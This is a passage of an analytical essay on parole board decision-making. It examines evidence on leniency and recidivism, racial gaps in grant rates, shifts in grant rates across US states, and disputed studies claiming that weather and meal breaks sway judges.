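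Different versions of the Quebec research seem to contradict each other about what parole does because they measure different outcomes. The 2022 paper reports that parole reduces recidivism by about 8 percentage points within five years, but it counts only new offences, not returns to prison for breaking parole conditions. The abstract of a retitled version, Marchand and Arbour's *Can Parole Reduce Both Time Served and Crime?*, reports that parole increases returns to prison.

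Arbour and colleagues give both results in their 2023 report:

| Effect of parole on | Within 1 year | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Return to prison for any reason | +17.6 points | +8.6 points |
| New offence | −1.4 points (not statistically significant) | −8.7 points |

The later work reports the same figures for new offences as the 2022 paper, so it adds an outcome without reversing the earlier finding. Arbour (2024), in *A Review of Practices to Reduce Recidivism*, repeats both conclusions. These conclusions are therefore current but may not be final, since Arbour (2025) lists the retitled paper as under revision for a journal.

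Parolees who break their conditions usually go back to prison for less time than they would have served without parole. In the 2022 estimates, parole cuts a prisoner's time on the current sentence by 119 days but adds 28 days for broken conditions. It also cuts time for later crimes by 26 days. In total, a paroled prisoner spends about 117 fewer days in prison over five years.

The evidence on new offences is weaker than the evidence on time served. The 95% confidence interval for the five-year reduction runs from 0.7 to 16.7 points, and the effect isn't statistically significant in the first three years. The reduction is clearest for prisoners with below-average risk scores, and Arbour and Marchand can't distinguish it from zero for the others. Still, they find no sign that Quebec's strict members prevented crime over five years by refusing parole to people their colleagues would have released.

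Pennsylvania's results are less favourable to leniency. In the first year after leaving prison, people who got parole because of lenient interviewers were 7 percentage points more likely to return to prison for breaking a parole condition than similar people released later. LaForest-Tucker also writes that early release increases arrests in that year, but his estimate is 1 percentage point with a standard error of 4, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

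LaForest-Tucker then looks at a two-year period starting five years after the hearing, when the original sentences had ended. Early release raises arrests in this period by 13 points, with a standard error of 8, which is worrying but also compatible with no effect. He concludes that Pennsylvania should refuse parole slightly more often if it wants to minimise returns to prison. The data support this much better for returns over broken parole conditions than for returns over new crimes.

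The prisoners whose release depends on who decides may differ between the two places. Only about 23% of eligible prisoners in Quebec get parole, all of them on short sentences, so a more lenient member there is still choosing among fairly low-risk people. Pennsylvania releases most applicants at the first hearing, and the additional people released by a lenient interviewer have often committed violent crimes. The Israeli study by Meier and colleagues, which relies on the timing of hearings, also found that early release reduced returns to prison.

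The Quebec data also help to test the claim that board members notice things about prisoners that the records miss. Parolees were 25.5 percentage points less likely than refused applicants to commit a new offence within five years. Adjusting for risk scores and other recorded traits reduces the difference to 8.3 points, almost the same as the 8.7-point reduction that parole itself is estimated to cause. If the hearings had helped members pick out prisoners who were safer than their records suggested, the adjusted difference should have been larger than the effect of parole. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some such skill, and the 8.7 points apply only to prisoners whose release depended on which member decided their case. But Arbour and Marchand themselves suggest that the risk scores may capture most of how members select people for parole.

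## Whether racial gaps in grants come from the board

Board members who differ in leniency may still all hold Black prisoners to a higher standard than white ones. Comparing the members' grant rates wouldn't reveal this shared bias. Wang notes that few states publish parole outcomes by group, but the data that exist suggest disparities. It is hard to determine how much of a disparity the board itself creates.

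### New York's figures

New York's prison system publishes a calendar of parole hearings and their results, which researchers compile every month for the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*. *Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (2024), by the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, uses these data and reports that the board released 34.79% of people of colour and 48.71% of white people from January to June 2024. The Center's May 2025 update, with the same title, extends the figures to March 2025.

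| Period | People of colour | White people | Gap | Relative gap (share of the white rate) | The Center's "% difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | 33.45% | 40.39% | 6.9 points | 17% | 18.80% |
| January 2022–March 2025 | 33.20% | 46.03% | 12.8 points | 28% | 32.38% |
| January–June 2024 | 34.79% | 48.71% | 13.9 points | 29% | 33.33% |

The last two columns differ because the Center divides the gap by the average of the two rates, not by the white rate. It explains this in its methods section, but then writes that the board was "33.33% less likely" to release a person of colour. Most readers will take that to mean a third below the white rate, but the rate for people of colour was 29% below it.

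Some press reports made the confusion worse. WAER's *Report finds worsening racial disparities in New York parole process* (2025) presents the rise from 19% to 32% as a gap that grew from 19 to 32 percentage points. The actual gap grew from about 7 points to about 13. A listener who knew that the board released 46% of white applicants would have concluded that it released only 14% of the others. Washington Square News, a student newspaper, subtracted 18.8% from 32.28% and called the result a 13.5% increase. The Center's measure rose by 13.5 percentage points, or 72%.

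How much the gap grew also depends on the measure. Between the two longer periods in the table, it grew by 85% when measured in percentage points, by 72% on the Center's measure and by 62% relative to the white rate. The release rate for people of colour hardly changed, while the rate for white people rose by almost 6 points. Explaining the wider gap therefore means explaining why the board began releasing a larger share of white applicants.

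The Center says it is no coincidence that the gap widened under Governor Kathy Hochul, who took office in August 2021. The gap was 10 points in 2020, 4 in 2021, 10 in 2022 and 14 in 2023. With thousands of hearings a year, chance alone would typically move it by little more than a point, so these swings need another explanation. But the gap was no wider in 2022 than in 2020, and the change of governor looks like a sharp break partly because the 2021 gap was unusually small. The gap of about 14 points since 2023 is new.

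The Center also estimates that equal rates would have produced 1,833 more grants to people of colour since 2022, and 4,152 more since 2016. The number of people affected may be smaller, because someone the board refuses can appear again and so account for several of the missing grants.

### What the raw rates leave out

None of these rates adjusts for the offence, the criminal record, the risk score or conduct in prison. Jason Williamson, the Center's executive director, told WAER that there is no rational explanation for the disparity, but raw rates can't rule one out. Suppose a board releases 60% of people convicted of property crimes and 30% of people convicted of violent crimes, whatever their race. If 40% of white applicants and 70% of other applicants have violent convictions, the board will release 48% of the white applicants and 39% of the others, a 9-point gap without any difference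 in treatment. Raw rates can also hide unequal treatment. If two groups have equal rates but one has much better prison records, the board may be holding that group to a higher standard.

For New York, the Vera Institute of Justice divides releases by all scheduled interviews, including postponed ones, so the result isn't quite a grant rate. It counts medical hearings and hearings on early release for deportation together with ordinary first hearings, and the racial mix may differ between these types of hearing. It also warns that the prison system encourages Latino people to choose another racial category, so some may appear in the figures as white.

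The corrections department has responded by pointing to how the board decides individual cases. A spokesperson told Amsterdam News (2025) that board members "cannot and do not solely consider the race of an individual", although nobody had accused them of considering only race. The spokesperson said the law requires the board to weigh factors including victims' statements, criminal history, achievements in prison and perceived risk, along with any recommendations from the prosecutor, the sentencing court and the defence lawyer. A panel of at least two members conducts each interview. In a news story that Black Agenda Report republished, the department's chief spokesperson said the board was the most diverse it had ever been, but wouldn't discuss the findings about race.

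The list of factors shows only that the gap could have an innocent cause, because members may apply a lawful factor more heavily to some applicants than to others. Jose Saldaña, who spent 38 years in prison and now directs a campaign to release older prisoners, told Amsterdam News that the board dwells on the crime when the applicant is Black or Latino but looks past it when a white applicant has similar accomplishments. Researchers could test his claim by comparing how much of each hearing transcript is about the crime.

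### Studies that adjust for the case

According to the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, the New York Times and the Albany Times Union both found that New York's racial gap persisted after they controlled for factors such as prior offences and the seriousness of the crime. This makes it less likely that differences in those factors explain the gap. A convincing comparison would also control for conduct in prison, risk scores and release plans, since the board considers them too.

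Research in Pennsylvania gives a different impression. *Mental Health Risk Factors and Parole Decisions* (Houser, Vîlcică and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,172 decisions from a random sample covering the first four months of 2008. The board had granted parole in 58% of them. The study was mainly about mental illness, but it tested race as a possible control and doesn't list it among the factors that predicted the decision. The strong predictors were mostly those the board's guidelines emphasise. Completing a prison programme tripled the odds of parole, and serious misconduct in the past year cut them by 92%.

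Odds are the number of releases divided by the number of refusals. For someone who would otherwise have an average chance of parole, a 92% cut in the odds lowers that chance from 58% to about 10%, a fall of about 48 points, not 92.

This is weak evidence that race made no difference. The sample had about 680 non-white people and 490 white people, few enough that chance could easily hide a raw gap of 5 or 6 points. New York's gap before 2022 was only slightly larger than that. Pennsylvania's board may also have been more even-handed. Researchers found no ethnic effect in Israeli parole decisions, so discretion doesn't always produce a racial or ethnic gap.

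Adjusting for prisoners' records can also hide unfair treatment by prison staff, because that treatment affects the records. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40 out of 100 prisoners break a rule. Guards write up 20 of the 40 in group A and 30 of the 40 in group B. The board releases 70% of prisoners with clean records and 20% of those with a write-up, regardless of group. It then releases 60 people from group A and 55 from group B. A researcher who adjusts for write-ups will find no gap, even though the groups behaved identically and group B had fewer releases because of how the guards treated it.

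Mental illness is a real example. In the Pennsylvania sample, the board released 29% of people with recorded hallucinations, delusions or violent fantasies, and 59% of the others. After Houser and colleagues adjusted for risk, programmes, misconduct and other factors, these symptoms had no significant effect on release. They conclude that the board seems to have followed its guidelines. But they also describe how mental illness can worsen a prisoner's disciplinary record. Prisons often treat self-injury and other symptoms as rule violations, and few states give officers more than four hours' training on mentally ill prisoners. In an earlier study, women prisoners with mental disorders were more than twice as likely as other women prisoners to face misconduct charges. Guards then often put mentally ill prisoners in isolation, which can keep them out of the programmes that the board rewards.

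The same thing would happen with race if guards wrote up Black prisoners more often for the same behaviour. Programme records could be biased in a similar way. In its comments on New York's proposed rules for people who offended as minors, the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2025) asks the board to consider whether a shortage of places, illness, disability or poverty kept an applicant out of rehabilitation. Risk scores have the same problem when they include arrests.

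Whether to adjust for discipline therefore depends on the question. A researcher should adjust for everything in the file to find out whether board members treat similar files differently, but can't assume the file is accurate when asking whether equally well-behaved prisoners have an equal chance of release. The adjusted gap may also be too large or too small if the board can see something the researcher can't, such as a victim's objection or a weak release plan.

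### The outcome test

Economists have tried to get around the problem of missing information by looking at what people do after release. If a board demands more of Black prisoners than of white ones, then the Black prisoners whom it barely releases should be safer than the white prisoners whom it barely releases. The argument has four steps:

1. The board estimates each prisoner's chance of reoffending from everything it knows, including things that researchers can't see.
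2. It releases the prisoner if that chance is below some threshold.
3. An unbiased board uses the same threshold for everyone. A biased board might accept a 30% chance from one group and only a 20% chance from another.
4. The prisoners just below the threshold will then reoffend at different rates: about 30% in the favoured group and about 20% in the other.

To use the test, researchers must identify the people the board barely released, but they don't have to reconstruct its reasoning. They usually see only the average reoffending rate of everyone released, which can be badly misleading.

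Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 80 people have a 10% chance of reoffending and 20 have a 30% chance. In group B, 20 people have a 10% chance, 50 have a 20% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. The table compares an even-handed board with one that is stricter with group B.

| | Group A, 30% threshold | Group B, 30% threshold | Group B, 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 100 | 100 | 70 |
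| Expected to reoffend | 14 | 21 | 12 |
| Average reoffending rate | 14% | 21% | 17% |
| Rate among those barely released | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The even-handed board uses a 30% threshold for both groups. The people it releases from group B reoffend more on average than those from group A (21% against 14%), so someone who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the board was too easy on group B. The other board refuses 30 people from group B whom it would have released had they been in group A. Group B's average is still higher, at 17%, so someone using the same test would conclude that this board was also too easy on group B, even though it is biased against them. The averages mislead because group A has many more people well below the threshold.

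This problem is smaller in parole because a board chooses when to release someone as well as whether to. Suppose a prisoner's risk falls slowly and the board holds him until his risk reaches the threshold. He will be close to the threshold when he leaves, and so will everyone else the board made wait, so the average rate for those people is a fair guide to the threshold. *The Effect of Parole Board Racial Composition on Prisoner Outcomes* (Godfrey, Tan and Zapryanova, 2024) reports that the board waits in this way in the model used in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Parole Release* (Mechoulan and Sahuguet, 2015).

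Real boards fit the model only roughly. Hearings may be months or years apart, and a prisoner's risk could fall from 35% to 15% between two of them. We also can't learn where the threshold is from prisoners who were already well below it when they became eligible. Boards may also properly set a lower threshold for people who might commit violent crimes, as Dawson observed in the 1950s. A difference between groups who tend to commit different crimes therefore needn't be due to racial bias.

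Godfrey and colleagues summarise the two best-known applications of the test to parole, and neither found evidence of prejudice against minority prisoners. *Testing for Racial Prejudice in the Parole Board Release Process* (Anwar and Fang, 2015) used Pennsylvania data from 1999 to 2003 and found that the time prisoners of each race served was consistent with how often they reoffended. Mechoulan and Sahuguet used national data and found that Black parolees broke the terms of their parole more often than white parolees. If boards were harder on Black prisoners, the test predicts that Black parolees would break those terms less often.

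But a parole violation is recorded only if an officer notices it and decides to report it. If officers watch Black parolees more closely, the recorded violation rate for Black parolees will be too high, and the outcome test will make the board look more lenient towards Black prisoners than it is. There is some evidence that the choice of officer affects outcomes. LaForest (2022), a working paper that Godfrey and colleagues cite, found that Pennsylvania parolees assigned to an officer of a different race were 6% more likely to reoffend and 3% more likely to commit a minor violation. New convictions would be a better measure, though they too depend partly on policing.

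### Black members on Georgia's board

Changes in the board's membership offer a more direct way to examine its role. Police and prison staff don't start treating people differently when the governor appoints a new board member. If the gap in grant rates between similar Black and white prisoners changes when the membership does, the board must have been responsible for at least that part of the gap.

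Georgia's board has five members, who decide from files alone. An examiner prepares the file. Guidelines produce a recommended release month based on the severity of the crime and the prisoner's estimated chance of success on parole. The file then goes to one member at a time, in random order, until three vote the same way. Each member can see the earlier votes and may accept the recommended month, change it or refuse parole. Between 1980 and 2008 the board followed the recommendation 57% of the time and chose a later month 32% of the time.

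Georgia treats the individual votes as state secrets, so Godfrey and colleagues couldn't compare Black and white members directly. Instead they compared prisoners whose files were ready at times when the board had different proportions of Black members. Six of the 23 people who served on the board over the whole period were Black. They adjusted for each prisoner's record, crime and guideline score, and for the board's average tenure and its proportions of women and Republican appointees.

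When the Black share of the board rose by 10 percentage points, the board became about 5.6 points less likely to give a Black prisoner a later date than the guidelines recommended, and 5.2 points more likely to give an earlier one. Black prisoners also served less time, although their chance of ever getting parole hardly changed. For white prisoners, the board departed from the guidelines slightly less often in both directions. Fewer Black prisoners returned to prison within three years, so there is no sign that the extra leniency was reckless.

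The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Godfrey and colleagues write that a 10% increase in the minority share lowered three-year returns among Black prisoners by almost 16 percentage points. One seat on a five-member board is 20%, so taken literally, replacing one white member with a Black member would cut returns by about 32 points. Only 33% of all prisoners in the study returned.

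They also find that the first Black member accounts for most of the effect and that further ones add little, which would explain why the effects can't simply be multiplied. But the board had no Black members during only one stretch, in the late 1980s. The finding therefore depends heavily on comparing that stretch with other years, when Georgia's prisons, drug laws or supervision of parolees may have been different. Adjusting for general trends reduces this problem but can't fully solve it.

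Godfrey and colleagues have become more cautious about the method. In the abstract of an earlier version, Godfrey, Tan and Zapryanova (2023) say they use the random assignment of prisoners to board members. In the 2024 version, Godfrey and colleagues explain that they can't do this because they don't know who voted on which case. They instead check whether the prisoners' recorded traits changed along with the board, and find mostly no relationship and a few very small ones.

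The Georgia results are also a problem for the outcome test. When the board was all white, Black parolees broke the terms of their parole more often than white parolees with the same guideline score. Under the test, this means the board was, if anything, too lenient with Black prisoners. Once the board had a Black member, it treated Black prisoners even more leniently, and the gap in violations closed. If a board only chose which risks to accept, more leniency should have widened that gap.

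One explanation is that boards set parole conditions as well as deciding whom to release. Boards with more Black members sent Black parolees to alcohol counselling more often and ordered drug assessments less often, and Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the counselling may have helped. The Quebec results are similarly ambiguous, because parole there usually came with a stay in a halfway house. If a board gave one group useless conditions, that group would commit more violations, which would count as evidence of leniency under the outcome test.

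### Tying a gap to the board

The raw rates from New York show the gap that applicants face and can help researchers decide where to look. A sudden change in the gap is better evidence about the board than a steady gap, because policing and criminal records usually change slowly. But the mix of applicants can change quickly. Before blaming the commissioners for the higher white release rate since 2022, researchers would have to check whether white applicants' offences, records or types of hearing had changed.

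An adjusted gap is stronger evidence against a board when the researcher has seen more of the file. If the gap disappears after adjustment, the board is probably following its records, and researchers have to look for any unfairness there. The outcome test can show that a board applied different standards only if it isolates the people the board narrowly decided to release and measures their later conduct in the same way for every group. The Pennsylvania and national findings make strong prejudice less likely on the boards they cover, but they don't rule out a modest double standard, and they provide little evidence about New York today. Georgia's results are the best evidence here that a board can itself change the gap, though they come from one state and the size of the effect is uncertain.

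A stronger test would compare racial gaps between randomly assigned board members. Suppose two New York commissioners were assigned cases at random, and each released 48% of their white applicants. One released 44% of Black applicants and the other 32%, so their gaps were 4 and 16 points. Since random assignment gave them similar applicants, the 12-point difference would have to come from the commissioners, regardless of how police or guards had treated the applicants earlier.

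This comparison would still miss a double standard that all the commissioners shared. To detect that, researchers could compare the later records of Black and white people who got parole only because they drew a lenient commissioner. These people are close to the threshold, so the comparison would avoid the main flaw of the outcome test, though it would need many cases.

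## Whether the year, the news and the weather move grants

LaForest-Tucker compares Pennsylvania's board members within each year, so his results can't show whether all of them became stricter at once. Over several years, though, a state's grant rate can change by much more than the 10-point gap he found between strict and lenient members.

### Alabama, 2017 to 2026

Alabama's board granted parole in 55% of its decisions in fiscal year 2017 and in 8% in 2023, a relative fall of 85%. The figures below come from the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *September 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025). Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

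| Fiscal year | Parole decisions | Paroles granted | Parole grant rate | Pardon grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,052 | 2,270 | 38% | 76% |
| 2017 | 6,998 | 3,847 | 55% | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,993 | 3,730 | 53% | 80% |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 1,368 | 31% | 79% |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 548 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 648 | 15% | 27% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 409 | 10% | 57% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 312 | 8% | 59% |
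| 2024 | 2,786 | 565 | 20% | 63% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 589 | 23% | 67% |

The rate had risen by 17 points in the two years before 2017, so 55% was a recent peak. Then a recently released parolee murdered a family, and the governor imposed a moratorium on parole, according to Temple University. The board's leadership also changed around 2019, and Lee, writing in the Davis Vanguard, links the low rates to that change.

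The pardon figures help to separate these two events. The same board decides pardons, which forgive a conviction but don't release anyone from prison. In 2019 the parole rate dropped by 22 points while the pardon rate hardly moved, which looks like a reaction to the crime. In 2020 the pardon rate fell too, by nearly half. A stricter board could explain both falls. A change in the prison population is unlikely to, because people seeking pardons are mostly a different group from people seeking parole.

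Alabama's board also has its own guidelines, which state law requires. They take account of risk, the severity of the offence, behaviour in prison and the views of victims and police. The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020) shows that the guidelines favoured release in 71% of cases that year up to July, while the board granted parole in 17%. In fiscal 2025 the guidelines favoured release in 79% of cases, or about 2,020 people, and the board released 589.

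The bureau also publishes a "conformance rate", but its figures for 2020 (48%) and 2025 (29%) can't be compared, because the bureau must have calculated them differently. A footnote defines the rate as the share of decisions that matched the guidelines, but the 2025 figures are the number of grants divided by the number of recommended grants (in September 2025, 53 divided by 144, or 37%). The same calculation for 2020 gives only 24% (17% divided by 71%). In fiscal 2025 the board and its guidelines agreed in at most 44% of cases, and agreement was that high only if the guidelines supported every release.

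A gap this large shows that the board rarely followed its own policy, but not that the people it refused were safe to release. Speakin' Out News' *Alabama parole rate far short of board's own recommended guidelines* quotes a report in which the bureau acknowledged that nobody had yet validated the guidelines as a predictor.

In October 2024 legislators questioned the board's chair, Leigh Gwathney, about the low grant rates (Alabama Public Radio, 2024). Hal Nash replaced her in July 2025. The board granted 107 of 646 requests (17%) from April to June, and 200 of 676 (30%) from July to September. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 percentage points, and the guidelines favoured release in a similar share of cases in both periods.

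This is good evidence that the board changed rather than the prisoners, but the new chair's vote can't be the whole reason. Nash missed the first two days of hearings after his appointment, and the board granted 32.4% of requests without him (Alabama Political Reporter, 2025). The remaining members may have voted differently without Gwathney, or responded to the criticism. The board also revised its guidelines that month, adding credit for education and a neutral category (Alabama Political Reporter, *Parole Board updates guidelines to refine decision-making process*, 2025), so the guideline figures from before and after July may not be fully comparable.

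The rate fell back to 17% in October and 16% in November, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* (2025). It was 20% for fiscal 2026 up to August, or 560 grants in 2,752 hearings, according to ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability*, an unofficial site that compiles the bureau's reports. Applicants in August 2025 got parole about twice as often as applicants in April or October of that year.

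### New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts

New York's decline has taken longer. *The Unlikely Friendship Helping Drive NY Parole Reform Fight* (Rippetoe, 2023) reports that the board released nearly 60% of the people it interviewed in 1998 and 36% in 2022. Martin Horn, who ran the state's parole division under Governor Mario Cuomo, told Rippetoe that overcrowding had once pushed the rate up. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the state expected the board to release 65% of first-time applicants to keep within its budget. The rate dropped after George Pataki, who had promised to be tough on crime, became governor in 1995.

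Horn concludes that the governor sets the board's basic policy. Governors have the means to do so. In 2023, the governor could replace ten of the 17 commissioners at any time because their terms had expired. But the number of interviews also fell from over 12,000 in 2017 to under 6,500 in 2022, so the mix of cases may have changed.

Pennsylvania's change was much more sudden. In September 2008 a recently released parolee killed a Philadelphia police officer, and Governor Edward Rendell immediately stopped all parole releases in the state until an independent inquiry reported on the system. Earlier that year the board had granted parole in 58% of the cases that Houser and colleagues sampled, so the halt was the kind of overnight change Reitz complains about.

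The inquiry team at Temple University received 159 unsolicited letters from prisoners and their families. One man wrote that he had a job lined up but couldn't tell his eight-year-old daughter whether he would be home. Chen and colleagues analysed the letters in 2024 and found that the moratorium had eroded prisoners' trust in parole. People who write such letters are probably angrier than average, so the letters are better evidence of what the moratorium did to some families than of what most prisoners thought.

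Grant rates can also rise when a parole board's chair changes. BINJ's *Parole In Massachusetts*, an article from a Boston journalism non-profit, compares the board's decisions under successive chairs on prisoners serving life sentences. The board granted 26% of 392 requests under Paul Treseler, 45.6% of 456 under Glorianne Moroney and 65.8% of 366 under Tina Hurley. For other prisoners, Hurley's rate wasn't much higher than her predecessors'. Part of the increase could have come from new applicants, since a court ruling, *Commonwealth v. Mattis*, gave a chance of parole to people serving life without parole for crimes they committed before turning 21.

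### A harder pool or a harsher board

Officials often explain a falling grant rate by pointing to the applicants. Alaska's board refused 58% of applicants in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. In Alaska Public Media's *Lawmakers question low rates of parole at board member confirmation hearing* (2026), board member Steve Meyer says a change in the law reduced grants and many applicants had missed prison programmes during the pandemic. He adds that the rate has "a bit of an ebb and flow" because it depends on the candidates. A board can legitimately consider whether applicants completed programmes, although a prisoner whose course closed in 2020 might still call a refusal on that ground arbitrary.

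A change in the pool of applicants fits California's numbers quite well. CalMatters' *Many California prisoners get a second chance* (2026) reports that the grant rate fell from 39% in 2018 to below 25% in 2025, while the state was opening parole to more people. The board held 5,226 hearings in 2018 and about 8,000 in 2025, so it granted parole roughly 2,000 times in each year. Applicants over 60, many of whom spent decades in prisons with few programmes, rose from 19% of hearings in 2013 to 32%. The board may have applied the same standard to more people who didn't meet it, but an unspoken limit on releases would produce the same totals.

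Louisiana's parole board appears to have become stricter after Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that the board freed 858 people in the two years before he took office and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714 because a new law required a low risk score and three years without a disciplinary offence. The share of hearings that ended in release fell from 48% to 26%. At 48%, the board would have released about 343 people from the 714 hearings, so fewer hearings account for roughly three quarters of the decline and a stricter board for the rest. The fall in the release rate is more surprising than the fall in hearings, because the new rules had already excluded the riskier applicants. Landry had by then appointed five of the board's seven members.

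Alabama has published enough to allow a partial test. If its pool had simply become riskier, prisoners at the same risk level should have kept the same chance of parole. The Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Yearly Totals Parole Decision Outcomes & Guideline Conformance* (2020) shows that they didn't:

| Risk level | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020, to July | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 19% | 26% |
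| Moderate | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| High | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| Very high | 12% | 16% | 3% |

The board released 31% of applicants in 2019 and 23% in 2025. It would have released 33% of the 2025 applicants if it had granted parole at the 2019 rates for their risk levels, so the mix of risk levels had, if anything, become slightly more favorable to release.

Risk scores leave out a lot, including the crime. In fiscal 2025 the board granted parole to 11% of people convicted of violent offences and 34% of the others. At those rates, even a pool with no violent offenders would have had a grant rate of 34%, far below the 53% of 2018. A more violent prison population is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall. But the bureau's tables cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether non-violent, low-risk prisoners with clean records were treated the same in 2018 and 2023.

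Individual records from both years would allow that comparison. A better test would be to have today's members decide a few hundred cases from 2017 again, with the dates and outcomes removed from the files. Researchers could also apply the outcome test to both boards. The state presumably has most of the records, but nobody seems to have published any of these tests for Alabama.

In the 2025 figures, low-risk applicants did hardly better than moderate-risk ones, which also raises a question about what the board responds to. Holmes (2026), in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*, reports the same pattern in an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The analysis found that opposition at the hearing, which applicants in Alabama don't attend, sharply reduced their chances of release.

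### Whether a change of policy is arbitrary

Some people would say none of this is arbitrary. Voters are entitled to choose a more cautious parole system, and Landry campaigned on being tough on crime. Somebody has to decide how much extra time in prison a given reduction in crime justifies, and most statutes leave that largely to the board. On this view, a prisoner refused in 2023 who would have been released in 2017 faced a different policy, which may be a bad one but applies to everyone. A notorious crime can also expose a fault in how the board assesses risk, and Pennsylvania's inquiry was meant to find out whether one had.

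A prisoner could answer that another man's crime is no evidence about him. Alabama's board granted parole more than 3,700 times a year before grants fell, so one more murderer among those released barely changes the estimated risk of the rest. If the legal test and the file are the same, the date of the hearing has decided the case. The prisoner usually can't choose that date, and may have pleaded guilty or spent years on courses expecting the old standard to apply.

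Both answers have some merit, and which is better seems to depend on whether officials put the change in writing. Louisiana's new eligibility rules are harsh, but legislators voted for them and a prisoner can read them. Alabama's refusals are much harder to defend as policy, because the board's written policy favoured release in most of the same cases. The lower grant rate among Louisiana prisoners who met the new rules is hard to defend for a similar reason. Shaffer advises critics of California's board to change the law, and that advice applies to governors too.

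### Hot days

The weather should not affect who gets asylum, but Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, claimed that it affects American immigration judges' decisions. They compared cases from the same city and time of year between 2000 and 2004, adjusting for the judge, the applicant's nationality, air pollution and other weather conditions. Judges were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to grant asylum on a day 10°F warmer. The abstract reports this as a 6.55% decrease, relative to the average grant rate of about 16%.

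The buildings were air-conditioned, so Heyes and Saberian suggested that outdoor heat affects judges' mood or appetite for risk. Their checks seemed to support the finding. The effect almost vanished when they used the temperature from the day before or after, as it should if only the weather on the day matters. They also found that the grant rate of California's parole board in 2012–15 fell by 1.56 points for every 10°F rise in temperature.

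Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School went through their data and code. In *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), he found that seven courts had weather from the wrong city. A court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had the weather of Arlington, Texas. The daily averages covered 6am to 4pm Greenwich time instead of local time. The data left out every case from 2001 because pollution readings were missing. Applicants had withdrawn or abandoned 27% of the cases, and Heyes and Saberian had counted these as refusals by the judge.

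The estimated effect shrank as he corrected these errors:

| Version of the analysis | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 206,924 | −1.07 points |
| Weather from the right place and time | 202,963 | −0.67 |
| Better pollution data, with the 2001 cases restored | 248,587 | −0.48 |
| Only cases that a judge decided | 138,938 | −0.39 |
| Preferred version, 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 |

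The estimate of −0.39 has a standard error of 0.36, so it is compatible with both no effect and the original claim. The larger sample rules out the original claim. Its estimate is positive, but Spamann doesn't conclude that heat makes judges generous, because his most careful confidence interval just includes zero. He also found no effect of temperature on federal judges' decisions about whether to send convicted people to prison, in a sample of about 472,000 people. For comparison, he notes that the grant rates of a fairly lenient immigration judge and a fairly strict one differ by over 20 points on similar cases.

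Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, accepted several of the corrections but still called their main results "qualitatively unchanged". They got an estimate of −0.97 by leaving out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, on the grounds that many had applied under a special law on forced population control.

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, finds the exclusion of Chinese applicants unconvincing in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025). The exclusion would make sense if judges had little discretion over these applicants' claims, but one New York judge granted none of them and another granted 90%. Heyes and Saberian's method also produces a strong effect in the opposite direction for Chinese applicants alone, which is odd if mood could not affect judges' decisions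 about them. Roodman concludes that the best explanation for the original finding is that researchers and journals tend to select striking results, deliberately or not.

Spamann didn't reanalyse the California parole hearings. Heyes and Saberian first estimated a fall of 1.56 points per 10°F for 2012–15, which grew to 3.57 points after they dropped hearings that had ended without a decision. Roodman obtained the board's records for 2016–19, applied the same method and estimated a fall of 0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.78. His estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 1.56 points, but it is hard to reconcile with one of 3.57 points, and nobody has explained why heat would have stopped affecting the board's decisions in 2016.

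## The hungry-judges study and the case against it

The claimed effect of hot weather was small even in the original study, but the best-known claimed effect of timing on parole decisions is much larger. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* that Israeli judges ruled in favor of about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break.

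Kahneman edited the paper for the journal that published it. In a bestseller the same year, he wrote that the data were best explained by "tired and hungry judges" falling back on refusing parole. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) reports that the paper had been cited more than 1,400 times by October 2021, and objects to its use as an argument for algorithms in court. The paper's critics mostly accept that success rates fell during each session, but they doubt that hunger or fatigue was the reason.

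### Fifty days of hearings

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings from 50 days spread over ten months. The eight judges had 22 years' experience on average and chaired two boards that together handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Parole requests made up 78% of the sample. The rest concerned smaller matters, such as removing a parolee's tracking device or moving someone to another prison.

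The judges stopped twice a day to eat, once for a late-morning snack and once for lunch, so each day had three sessions. They chose when to stop, and heard between 2 and 28 cases before the first break. A typical day had about 23 cases, and a typical case took six minutes.

The judges ruled against the prisoner in 64.2% of cases. This figure includes deferrals, which Danziger and colleagues counted as refusals because a deferral leaves the prisoner where he is. Deferrals made up 48.4% of the refusals. So of every 100 rulings, about 36 favoured the prisoner, 33 were outright refusals and 31 were deferrals, which lasted about a month on average. Excluding deferrals, the success rate was 52%.

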